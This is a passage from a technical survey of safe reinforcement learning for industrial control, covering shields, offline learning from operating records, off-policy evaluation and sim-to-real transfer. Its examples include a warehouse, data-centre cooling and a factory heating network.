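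*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) measures the loss as "recovery regret", the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward after following the fallback for one step. In its example, a robot's fallback stops it in front of an obstacle that it could have driven around. The method still uses the fallback to test whether a state is recoverable, but when the test fails, a planner searches several steps ahead for the most rewarding actions that pass only through recoverable states. The planner uses the policy's own estimate of long-term reward to account for rewards beyond those steps.

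On 13 simulated tasks, this method triggered the shield 76% less often than ordinary predictive shielding and earned 29% more reward. It penalised the policy for each trigger, a practice that hurt the microgrid agent. One likely reason for the difference is that Banerjee and colleagues also let the policy learn from the planner's better alternatives. Regret shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, but computation grows exponentially.

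The other source of caution is planning for the worst case, which becomes less likely with every step of look-ahead. Demand has a 1 in 16 chance of staying at 10 units for two days in a row, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying there for five. A warehouse with a five-day delivery time would therefore turn down many orders to prevent something that might happen once in several years.

One solution is to accept a small risk. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) allows an action if the system can recover with probability at least 1 − ε_t, where the tolerances ε_t for all steps add up to the total permitted risk. If the warehouse manager accepted a 10% risk on today's order, the shield would allow an order of 20 units, which causes an overflow 6.25% of the time.

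If a system makes a decision every minute, a total risk of 1% over a year, divided equally among its 525,600 decisions, allows each one a risk of about 1 in 53 million. A shield that estimated risks this small by sampling would need tens of millions of simulated runs per decision. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid sampling by calculating the range of likely outcomes directly, but at this level of risk the shield will behave almost as cautiously as one that plans for the worst case.

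### Errors in the model

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes shields as well suited to hard limits but notes that they require detailed knowledge of the system. If that knowledge is wrong, the shield may treat a dangerous action as safe.

Goodall and Belardinelli's method learns the model from experience using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error, which is wider where data are scarce. The shield therefore intervenes often early in training and less often as the agent collects data. The method can start safely only if engineers supply a safe fallback and its invariant set before learning begins, the dynamics are smooth, and disturbances stay within known bounds.

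Engineers can also train the shield. Oh and colleagues compared two filters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. The first used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. The second simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and approved the action only if the car stopped safely. It allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either task. This filter needed an accurate simulator, but it could tolerate a badly trained fallback because a fallback that failed to stop the car would also fail in the simulation.

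### When the fallback is unsafe

Many operations have no safe equivalent of stopping a car. If the microgrid switches everything off, the village loses power. The microgrid's fallback is to start a generator, but neither of the two scenarios includes a generator that fails to start. To protect against this, a utility would have to add a third scenario, and the shield would then keep more equipment running.

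The existing controller is an attractive fallback because operators know and trust it, but its good record covers only the states it normally reaches. The industry rule for the microgrid always keeps one generator on, so it never has to recover from having both generators off and a nearly empty battery. A learned policy could bring the microgrid to that state. The rule could then order a start, but a generator produces only 100 kW during its 3-minute warm-up, and the village's demand never falls below 180 kW.

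The warehouse has the same problem. The rule "Order 40 whenever stock is at 70 or below" never caused an overflow when orders arrived on the same day, but with 70 in stock and 40 on the way, it can lead to a stock of 130 tomorrow night. Installing it as a fallback because of its past record would make the warehouse less safe than placing no orders at all. The shield has to simulate the fallback from the state the agent would reach and treat it as untested from any other state.

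A safe fallback must also take over correctly. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of how self-driving vehicles respond to failures, warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems can fail in its own ways, and that researchers working on algorithms pay little attention to this. The microgrid's fixed starting order addresses one such failure, since the older controller would otherwise take over a combination of running generators that it was not designed to handle.

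An event outside the model, such as the delivery error in the section on infeasible actions, can also put the system in a state from which the fallback cannot recover. The proof no longer applies there, and the algorithm carries out the fallback's action whether or not it helps. The plan therefore needs a further step, such as calling an operator or disconnecting part of the village's load so that the clinic keeps its power.

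## Learning from operating records

Shielding and training in a simulator both require a good model of the plant. Many operators lack such a model but have years of records showing sensor readings, what the existing controller did and what happened next. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on these records, so the training itself cannot cause a violation on the live system.

Operators have practical reasons to prefer offline learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a team that trained its cooling agent offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that simulators of server rooms take a lot of calibration and still differ from the real room. Researchers who ran a learned controller at an industrial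 research site plan to try offline learning for a similar reason, to depend less on detailed simulation (*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, 2026).

### Why unrecorded actions look good

Suppose the warehouse has records of 400 days that each began with 70 units in stock. Under the old rule, it ordered 20 units on 100 of those days, 40 units on 280 days and 60 units on 20 days, but never 80 units.

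Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For each recorded step, Q-learning moves the estimate towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The records supply the reward r and the next state s′, but the maximum is taken over every possible order, including the order of 80 that nobody placed. The network has to estimate the value of that order from the other orders. The estimate is selected as the maximum if it is too high, but has no effect if it is too low. After an overestimate, an online agent would order 80, overflow the warehouse and correct the estimate, but an offline learner never gets that feedback.

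Taking the highest of several estimates leads to overestimation even when each estimate is unbiased. If four orders are each worth exactly 100, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, the highest estimate averages 108.75. The target passes this error back to the previous state, then to the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error at every step would eventually inflate the estimates by more than 860. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both effects, and *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that the usual stabilising techniques from online learning reduce the overestimation only slightly.

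In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a hotel's cooling valves. When they trained a plain version of their algorithm on the logs, its value estimates stuck at their programmed limit, and its valve settings drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's.

It can also be hard to tell cause from effect in operating records. The hotel's controller opens a valve because a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms appear together in the logs. An earlier version of the system predicted the effect of an action by looking up similar moments in the logs, and for some rooms it linked open valves with heat instead of predicting that opening a valve would cool the room.

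The same thing could happen in the warehouse. If the manager ordered 60 only before holidays, when she knew customers would buy a lot, the records would show no overflows after an order of 60. A learner without the holiday calendar would conclude that 60 always fits, and more records of the same kind would strengthen the mistake.

### Imitation and pessimism

The most direct remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. A method called TD3+BC chooses the policy that maximises

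$$\lambda\,Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 ,$$

where a is the recorded action and λ sets how much the policy trusts the value estimates. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that every extra unit ordered adds 2 to the future reward, and the recorded order is 40. The best order under this formula is 40 + λ, so the policy orders 45 if λ is 5 and 60 if λ is 20. Without the second term, it would order as much as it could.

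TD3+BC is simple, but in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) it was the strongest of the established methods on NeoRL2, a benchmark with delays, disturbances and limited data. Its weakness is that it keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so the policy will be mediocre if those actions were.

Pessimistic methods allow larger departures from past decisions but assume that actions with few records are worse than they look. Suppose the average daily profit in the records is 100 after an order of 40 and 106 after an order of 60, with a standard deviation of 30 in both cases. Subtracting two standard errors gives 96.4 for the order of 40, which was placed on 280 days, and 92.6 for the order of 60, which was placed on only 20. The learner therefore orders 40. With the same averages and standard deviations, it would order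 60 if the records contained at least 40 days of that order.

A neural network has no such counts for every situation, so conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The penalty's first term is close to the highest estimate in the state, and its second is the estimate for the recorded action. Reducing the penalty lowers the estimate of any unrecorded action that looks much better than the recorded one. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes methods that train several models of the plant and penalise actions on which the models disagree. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from actions in the data, so it does not need to estimate the value of unrecorded actions.

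This caution has drawbacks when data are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that patchy records can lead engineers to choose overly conservative algorithms. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), researchers used a small set of past experiments to compare several offline methods for controlling a fusion plasma. For the real experiment, they chose PPO, an ordinary online algorithm, which needs a model of the system to train on.

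### Estimating cost as well as reward

Constrained versions learn a second value function for cost, just as the CMDP tracks cost separately from reward. A learner looking for low-cost actions will favour those whose cost it has underestimated. A pessimistic learner therefore has to overestimate cost, whereas it underestimates reward.

On average, 10 of the 20 recorded days with an order of 60 should have ended in an overflow, but suppose that by luck only 6 did. The estimated overflow rate is then 0.3 instead of 0.5. With a budget of 0.1 overflows a day, the learner would order 60 on a third of days and cause 0.17 overflows a day. Adding two standard errors raises the estimate to about 0.5, so the learner orders 60 on 20% of days and meets the budget.

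COptiDICE, another constrained method, learns a weight for each recorded decision so that the weighted records resemble those of a better policy, and it keeps the weighted cost within the budget. FISOR, as Zhan and colleagues describe it, aims to satisfy hard constraints. It uses the data to estimate the largest set of states from which the limits can hold, maximises reward inside that set and minimises violations outside it. All these methods still have to infer how dangerous an action is from what the old controller happened to do.

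### Testing a policy on another policy's records

Before installing a policy, an engineer wants an estimate of how it will perform. Off-policy evaluation makes that estimate from records that a different policy produced. The classic approach weights each recorded stretch by how much more likely the new policy π is to make the same decisions than the old policy π_b:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigg(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\Bigg)G_i .$$

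Here N is the number of stretches, T is the length of each, and G_i is the total reward in stretch i. The estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one takes, and if the recorded state contains everything the old policy relied on.

Suppose the old rule ordered 60 units at random on one day in 20, and the new policy always orders 60. A day with an order of 60 gets a weight of 20, and any other day gets a weight of zero. A three-day stretch gets a weight of 8,000 if all three orders were 60, which happens once in 8,000 stretches, and zero otherwise. A year contains 121 such stretches, so the estimate is zero in about 98.5% of years. In most of the other years, it is about 66 times the reward of the one matching stretch.

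*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this exponential growth the "curse of horizon". A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Most plant controllers also always respond to the same readings in the same way, so the old controller's probability of taking any different action is zero and the formula cannot be used.

Smaller changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy orders 60 on one day in 10 instead of one day in 20, the three-day weights lie between 0.85 and 8. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) belongs to a line of research that studies only such small changes to current practice.

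Researchers have also changed the estimator. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used logs from Chess.com, kept only the current step's weight and limited it to between 0.1 and 10. This reduced the noise but introduced bias. Fitted Q evaluation uses no weights and learns the new policy's values from the records. It can be badly biased where the records are sparse, as *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Doubly robust estimators combine weights with learned values and remain consistent if either part is accurate. When *NeoRL* (2021) tested evaluation methods on small datasets collected by cautious policies, they were hardly better than random choice at picking a good policy.

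Records from a cautious policy are least useful for estimating the risk of serious accidents. Suppose the warehouse can clear up one overflow, but overflows on three days in a row block the fire exit. Under the old rule, an overflow happens on one day in 40, so three in a row occur once in 64,000 three-day stretches, or about once in 526 years. Under the new policy, they occur in one stretch in eight. An estimate of the new policy's risk from a year of the old rule's records would almost certainly be zero.

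Engineers with a simulator can start more test runs in dangerous situations, then weight the results to correct for the extra runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does this for a walking robot that failed only once in about 2,800 ordinary runs. Engineers who have only plant logs can't do the same, because the old controller and its operators spent years avoiding the situations the engineers most need to see.

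### Departing only where the data suffice

Safe policy improvement starts from the existing controller and tries not to do worse. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, state the aim as

$$\Pr\big(V^{\text{new}}\ge V^{\text{old}}-\zeta\big)>1-\delta .$$

V is the expected total reward, ζ is the loss the operator can accept, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger loss.

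A widely used method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action as often as the old one did, even if that action is bad. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions looks best in the data. With a threshold of 50 and the 400 warehouse records, the new policy still orders 60 on 5% of days, and it orders 40 on the other 95% if the data favour 40 over 20.

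The guarantee needs a lot of data. For 11 stock levels and four order sizes, the general formula gives a threshold of about four million records for each order size at each stock level, equivalent to placing the same order daily for 11,000 years. This assumes a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and a permitted loss of a tenth of the highest possible value. In practice, engineers choose a much lower threshold and calculate the loss it might allow.

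Engelen and colleagues reduce the need for data by pooling records that follow the same probabilities. Demand at the warehouse doesn't depend on how much the manager ordered that morning, so all 400 days provide evidence about it. To find how often an order of 60 would have overflowed the warehouse, the manager can take each day's closing stock, subtract the actual delivery and add 60. This works even if nobody ever ordered 60. On their test problems, pooling records and removing clearly inferior actions made SPIBB several orders of magnitude more data-efficient.

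The guarantee from safe policy improvement covers average reward, which may hide a rare violation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines the method with a shield.

### A data centre cooled from its own logs

Zhan and colleagues also used known structure to make up for missing data, in one of the most detailed tests of offline learning on a working plant. They controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosted a large video-sharing website. Each unit has a fan and a cold-water valve, and the policy sets both every five minutes. That makes 22 settings in Room A, which has 11 units, and 20 in Room B, which has 10.

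The logs covered 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). They covered a narrow range of conditions because PID controllers had run the units throughout and operators seldom changed the temperature settings.

**The thermal model.** A graph neural network represents sensors and cooling units as points, and links the ones that are close together or affect each other. An encoder φ compresses the readings into a short description z_s and the control settings into z_a. One network, f, predicts how the description will change in the next step. Another, g, starts from the next state and predicts the change back. Training penalises any disagreement between them:

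$$\ell_{\text{sym}}=\big\lVert f(z_s,z_a)+g\big(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

If f predicts a rise of 0.3 and g predicts a fall of 0.3 from the new value, the penalty is zero. If g predicts a fall of 0.1, the penalty is 0.04. Other training terms make both predictions match the data and train the model to recover the original readings from its compressed description.

The idea comes from time-reversal symmetry, the principle that basic physical laws keep the same form when time runs backwards. *Look Beneath the Surface* (2023) introduced this symmetry to offline learning. Once warm and cold air mix in a real room, they do not separate by themselves, so the penalty is best understood as a consistency check on two learned predictions. The penalty is useful because it can be calculated for actions missing from the logs.

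**The policy.** The reward subtracts the cube of each fan speed, since fan power grows with the cube of speed, and a term for the valve openings. It also subtracts penalties that rise smoothly as the air in the cold aisles or leaving the cooling units approaches its limit. Weights bring all four terms to a similar scale. The policy then maximises

$$\lambda\,Q\big(\phi(s,\pi(s))\big)-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2-\ell_{\text{sym}}\big(\phi(s,\pi(s))\big).$$

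The first two terms come from TD3+BC, with Q applied to the compressed description. The third term discourages actions for which the forward and backward predictions disagree.

Zhan and colleagues compared candidate policies using off-policy evaluation and inspected their proposed actions before connecting any of them to the equipment. The software filtered out faulty sensor readings and averaged each command with the previous four. This averaging prevents abrupt movements, but it also means that a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to have its full effect. At first, the operator let the policy control only four units per room while PID ran the rest. The operator later raised the number to six, and finally to all of them. The team describes no run-time shield and acknowledges that penalties in the reward may not ensure safety in unusual conditions.

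The baseline was the existing PID controller. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use, with the reported savings in brackets.

| | PID | 4 units | 6 units | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.3–4.4 | 3.6–3.7 (15–18%) | 3.6 (16%) | 3.4 (21%) |
| Room B | 6.0 | 5.2 (14%) | 5.1 (16%) | 4.9 (20%) |

In more than 2,000 hours of experiments in 2024, the team observed no violation of a safety or operating limit, although that is too short to rule out rare ones. In a longer test in Room B, the policy ran four units for 14 days, and PID ran them for the next 14. Both kept the cold aisles below the 25°C limit, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load. It mostly slowed the fans and opened the valves slightly more.

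The headline saving of 14–21% covers only the cooling units inside the rooms, not the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water. With all units under its control, the policy reduced average power by about 4.5 kilowatts in Room A and 6.7 in Room B, where the servers together drew about 1,200. Wider valve openings could have moved some of the work to the chillers. A large shift is unlikely because the water temperature and pump speed stayed steady when the policy took over, but the study does not report chiller energy.

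The dates weaken the comparison too. The PID figures in the table come from two days in May, and the full-control figures from one to three days in the autumn. Before-and-after checks on the autumn days also showed a drop, so the season can't explain all of the drop in the table. Alternating the two controllers day by day would have made the comparison more convincing.

Zhan and colleagues tried the riskier comparisons on a small test installation with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22°C. Each method ran for six hours at three levels of load. Their method never exceeded the limit. CQL and CCA, a cooling algorithm designed for online learning, used less energy but did poorly at keeping the air below the limit. CQL's pessimism did not prevent this because it applies to the value of unfamiliar actions, not specifically to heat. Multiplying the cold-aisle penalty by 5 or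 10 had little effect on energy use and caused no violations. This is reassuring because fixed penalties caused trouble elsewhere, but each setting had only two six-hour runs.

### Results since the data-centre study

The same research group published a successor method in *Sample Efficient Offline RL via T-Symmetry Enforced Latent State-Stitching* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports better results from small datasets on standard benchmarks and in a real industrial test environment, but not in another production data centre. According to the original study's project page, the team is building a company around this work.

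Other live tests support this approach. The economics survey describes BCOOLER, an agent trained offline. At two commercial sites, it used 9% and 13% less chiller-plant energy than the existing rules and kept to the comfort limits about as reliably. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller that learned to regulate the acidity of algae tanks from PID records, then adjusted itself daily in real use. However, a policy that keeps learning on the plant needs the protections described in the earlier sections when it explores.

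It is less clear that cooling needs reinforcement learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists Zhan and colleagues' savings alongside a 17.9% cost reduction that Google achieved with model predictive control. The figures measure different things, and Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such reports may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. Meta trained its cooling agent in a simulator instead of on operating records.

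Ali and colleagues have not yet measured any savings from the hotel system. Since September 2026, its controller has calculated valve positions for 104 units, but only in shadow mode, where the software logs commands without carrying them out. They now train the policy to stay close to the deployed version's actions, so that each night's training changes it only a little. They plan a trial on alternate days, and estimate that it would take about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within 5 percentage points at 68% confidence, and about four months to measure a 5% saving to within 2.5 points.

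## Simulators, digital twins and the loss of performance on the real plant

In a simulator, an agent can safely try actions that are missing from the operating records. But it learns to control the simulator, and may perform worse on the real system. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

### Building and calibrating a simulator

Meta (2022) built a simulator of its data centres from equations for heat and airflow, partly in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. For each site, engineers enter the building's geometry, its materials and the efficiency of its cooling equipment, then reproduce the logic of the existing controls. A purely statistical model would be accurate in ordinary weather but unreliable in unusual weather, and a detailed simulation of the air currents would be too slow.

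To validate the simulator, Meta's engineers replayed a Texas winter storm from February 2021. They gave it the starting conditions and four recorded inputs: the outside air, the server load and the settings for temperature and airflow. Over 15 days, the simulated temperature of the air supplied to the servers differed from the measured one by 0.3°C on average, with no drift. On 24 random dates from the same year, the average error was 0.7°C.

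Calibration means adjusting uncertain parameters until the simulator's output matches measurements. Tran and Yücel (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Control of a Brayton Cycle Heat Pump*, did this for an experimental heat pump at the German Aerospace Center, tuning the compressor curves and the coefficients for heat and pressure loss. They had to recalibrate when new tests covered an operating mode missing from the earlier data. Afterwards, the error was below 2% for every main measurement. The temperature errors look small as percentages because they are relative to absolute zero, so the 1.06% error in the supply temperature is almost 5 degrees.

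The tests covered compressor inlet pressures down to 0.8 bar. Efficiency was still improving at that pressure, so the researchers let the agent lower it to 0.55 bar in simulation. The most efficient controller saved energy by lowering the inlet pressure during steady operation. That may work on the real machine, but nobody has checked the model below 0.8 bar.

A simulator also has to be fast. One training run for the heat pump used 4 million steps of 30 seconds, or almost four years of operation, and took 36 hours. *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023) trades some accuracy for speed by assuming that no heat passes between the floors of an office building. It also argues that a fully customised model would require nearly exhaustive knowledge of the building, some of which is impossible to obtain.

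### Small errors near a limit

Suppose the warehouse simulator has a capacity of 100 units, but a new sprinkler pipe has reduced the real capacity to 98. With 70 units in stock, the policy orders 40. This never causes an overflow in simulation, because even on a low-demand day, when demand is 10 units, the stock only reaches 100. In the real warehouse, the same order causes an overflow on one day in four. An order of 20 would be safe in both, but training favours 40 because it uses all the simulated space.

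Random variation has a similar effect. Suppose a server room has a limit of 25°C, and its temperature varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.25°C. Slower fans save energy, so the policy lets the simulated average rise to 24.5°C, and the simulated room exceeds the limit 2.3% of the time. If the real room is 0.3°C warmer than the simulated one, it exceeds the limit 21% of the time.

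Training also tends to produce policies that exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator overstates a machine's efficiency at low load, the policy will run the machine at low load more often. Validating the simulator under the existing controller may therefore understate its error under the new policy.

### Varying the simulator's parameters

Domain randomisation draws new parameters ξ for the simulator at the start of each training episode, so that the policy learns to cope with a range D of possible plants. With a violation budget, the problem becomes

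$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim D}\big[J_r(\pi,\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim D}\big[J_c(\pi,\xi)\big]\le d .$$

A policy can meet a safety budget on average over the simulated plants and still violate it on one of them. Suppose the simulated warehouse has a capacity of 98, 100 or 102 with equal probability. Ordering 40 every day causes an overflow on 25% of days at a capacity of 98 and never at the other two. The average is 8.3%, within the budget of 10%, but a real warehouse with a capacity of 98 would overflow 2.5 times as often as the budget allows.

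Tran and Yücel set the range for each parameter according to how well they knew its value. They varied the compressor curves by only 2% either way, and heat transfer and actuator delays by up to 40%. The trained controllers tracked the temperature and limited thermal stress in all 50 test variants. But these variants came from the same ranges used in training, and the researchers had not yet tried the controllers on the real heat pump.

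*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that the real system may lie outside the ranges chosen for the simulator's parameters, and that overly broad ranges make the policy overcautious. In the simulated robot tasks of *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), narrow ranges often helped, and widening them sometimes reduced the benefit. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important parameters as accurately as practical, randomising what remains uncertain, and testing the policy on settings not used in training.

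### Training against the worst plausible plant

Robust training requires the policy to meet the budget on every plausible plant. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, study this problem, which in the notation used so far is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi,P)\le d .$$

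The set 𝒫 contains every model within a chosen distance of the simulator. In the warehouse example, the policy has to meet the budget at a capacity of 98, so it can order 40 on at most 40% of days and must order 20 on the rest. If the real capacity is 100, the smaller orders lose sales unnecessarily.

The plant conditions that give the lowest reward may differ from those that give the highest cost. In inventory control, for example, high demand empties the shelves and low demand overfills them, so a policy designed for both worst cases is designed for two situations that cannot occur together.

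The ordinary Lagrangian method can fail here because the penalised problem may not have the same best value as the constrained one when the worst model changes with the policy. Ganguly and colleagues instead reduce the largest worst-case violation while it dominates, and otherwise improve the worst-case reward, much like the objective switching in CRPO. They prove that the method finds a policy within the budget if some good policy stays below the budget by a known margin. The proof assumes that the program can calculate the worst case for any policy, which is generally intractable unless the model's errors in different states are independent. Assuming independence adds caution, because it allows a pump to be at its worst in every state at once, even where a single physical fault could not produce that combination.

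For linear systems, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that a controller designed with well-chosen randomisation eventually improves with data as fast as one designed as if the fitted model were exact. Robust control can be useful with less data, because it can stabilise the system from a rough estimate. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion, that caution helps when the real system is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance.

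### Safety margins

A simpler precaution is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. Chemical engineers call the difference a *backoff*. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, train a network G to predict the worst value a constraint will reach between now and the end of a batch. The policy may choose only actions for which

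$$G(s,a)+b\le 0 ,$$

where b is the backoff. If a reactor must stay below 420 kelvin and b is 5, the policy treats 415 as the limit. The program simulates 1,000 batches with randomly varied parameters, counts the violations, and adjusts b until their frequency matches the target.

In a simulated process that makes a food colouring from bacteria, backoffs reduced the share of batches with a violation from 82% to 1%, and the final product concentration fell by only 2%. In a simulated reactor with limits on temperature and volume, violations fell from 44% to 9%, but output fell by 22%. Model predictive control violated a limit in 53% of batches in the first case and 66% in the second. Pan and colleagues gave it no backoff, so its poor result is evidence for safety margins more than for learning.

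Backoffs chosen this way cover only the uncertainty in the simulator. The 1,000 batches would not include the warehouse's sprinkler pipe unless somebody had thought to vary the capacity. Engineers can also set a margin by hand when they know what the simulator lacks. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026), the simulator omitted a coupling in a robot's gripper, so the researchers reduced the permitted movement from 2 centimetres to 1.5 and 1, and trained the policy further. This prevented damage to the real robot without a new simulator.

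### The ETA factory's heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, by Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, gives an unusually direct comparison of simulation and plant. The plant is the high-temperature heating network of the ETA Research Factory, which researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt use for experiments. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a boiler produces only heat. One storage tank can charge or discharge on command, and a second, passive tank buffers the flow between producers and consumers. The network should supply heat at 70°C during production and 55°C when it only heats the building.

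Every 180 seconds, the policy chooses one of three settings for each of the four controllable devices, which gives 81 combinations. The boiler and the heat and power units can be off or run at one of two temperature settings, and the storage tank can charge, discharge or idle. A mask enforces a minimum running time of three hours for the heat and power units. If the middle of the buffer tank gets hotter than 85°C or colder than 45°C (40°C in building mode), the existing rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range. This fallback acts only after the temperature has crossed a limit, unlike a predictive shield. Local controllers run the pumps and valves throughout.

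The researchers trained the policy in a Modelica simulator on seven-day episodes. Lademann, Clement and colleagues describe an earlier version of the simulator in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*. That version underestimated electricity by 13.3% and gas by 11.6% over 24 hours. In the later study, the calibrated simulator had errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days. These are errors in total energy, so errors at different hours can cancel out, and a small total error does not guarantee accurate tank temperatures. Several calibrated parameters also ended at the edge of their permitted range, a sign that the model was still missing something or that some measurements were wrong.

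The table compares the policy with the existing rules over 90 simulated days and three days on the plant.

| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: policy | Plant: rules | Plant: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expense (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
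| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the policy was 18% cheaper than the rules and kept closer to the target temperature. On the plant, it was 4% more expensive, and its temperature shortfall was more than three times that of the rules. Only its emissions remained slightly lower.

The plant test lasted only three days, and the tanks started at different temperatures under the two controllers. The simulated period was 30 times longer, so some of the change may come from the choice of days. Replaying the same three days in the simulator, from the measured starting temperatures, would separate this effect from errors in the model. The group's published data, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, also include plant runs with model predictive control and a market-based controller.

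### Hidden heat and delayed rewards

The policy used the storage tank constantly, often switching between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This steadied the network but did not shift generation to hours when electricity was expensive. The researchers blame the lack of forecasts in the state, the reward weights, and a discount factor that gave too little weight to the future.

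The discount factor matters because a day contains 480 decisions. With a factor of 0.99 per decision, a saving made 24 hours from now counts for less than 1% of its value. With 0.999 it counts for 62%, but a saving a week away counts for only 3%. A factor closer to 1 would give distant savings more weight, but the policy would then depend more on demand and prices that are harder to predict.

These faults alone cannot explain the loss of performance on the plant, because the policy behaved the same way in simulation and still outperformed the rules there. Errors in the simulator are a more likely cause, and the study notes that manufacturers often withhold details of how their equipment controls itself. The study does not measure how much each cause contributed.

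Partial observation may have made these errors worse. Hot water floats above cold water in a tank, and each tank has only three temperature sensors, so two tanks with identical readings can contain different amounts of heat. In training, the policy can learn how the three readings relate to the heat in the simulated tank. If the layers in the real tank mix differently, that relationship no longer holds, and the policy may try to discharge more heat than the tank contains.

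### Meta's data-centre cooling

Meta used its simulator to train a policy for a narrower task, setting the airflow into the server halls. The existing system continued to keep the supply air within 18–30°C and 13–80% humidity. Meta explained in 2024 that the training program starts from recorded conditions, tries different actions in the simulator, and trains the policy on the actions with the best rewards.

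The pilot began in one data-centre region in 2021. Over the next few years, it reduced the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within their limits. The 20% saving applies only to the fans, not to the whole cooling system. Because fan power grows roughly with the cube of speed, reducing airflow by about 7% would be enough to save this much.

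Meta's task was easier than the one in Darmstadt because the policy controlled a single setting and had no stored heat to plan around. Meta had also validated its simulator on air temperature, the quantity the policy had to keep within limits. But Meta does not compare the savings with the simulator's predictions in its accounts of the work, so the size of its sim-to-real gap is unknown.

*Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (Meta, 2026) reports that Meta had extended the method to its air-cooled data centres by August 2026, but still gives only the pilot's figures for savings. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use closed-loop liquid cooling, so the airflow results don't apply directly to them.

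### When the plant differs or changes

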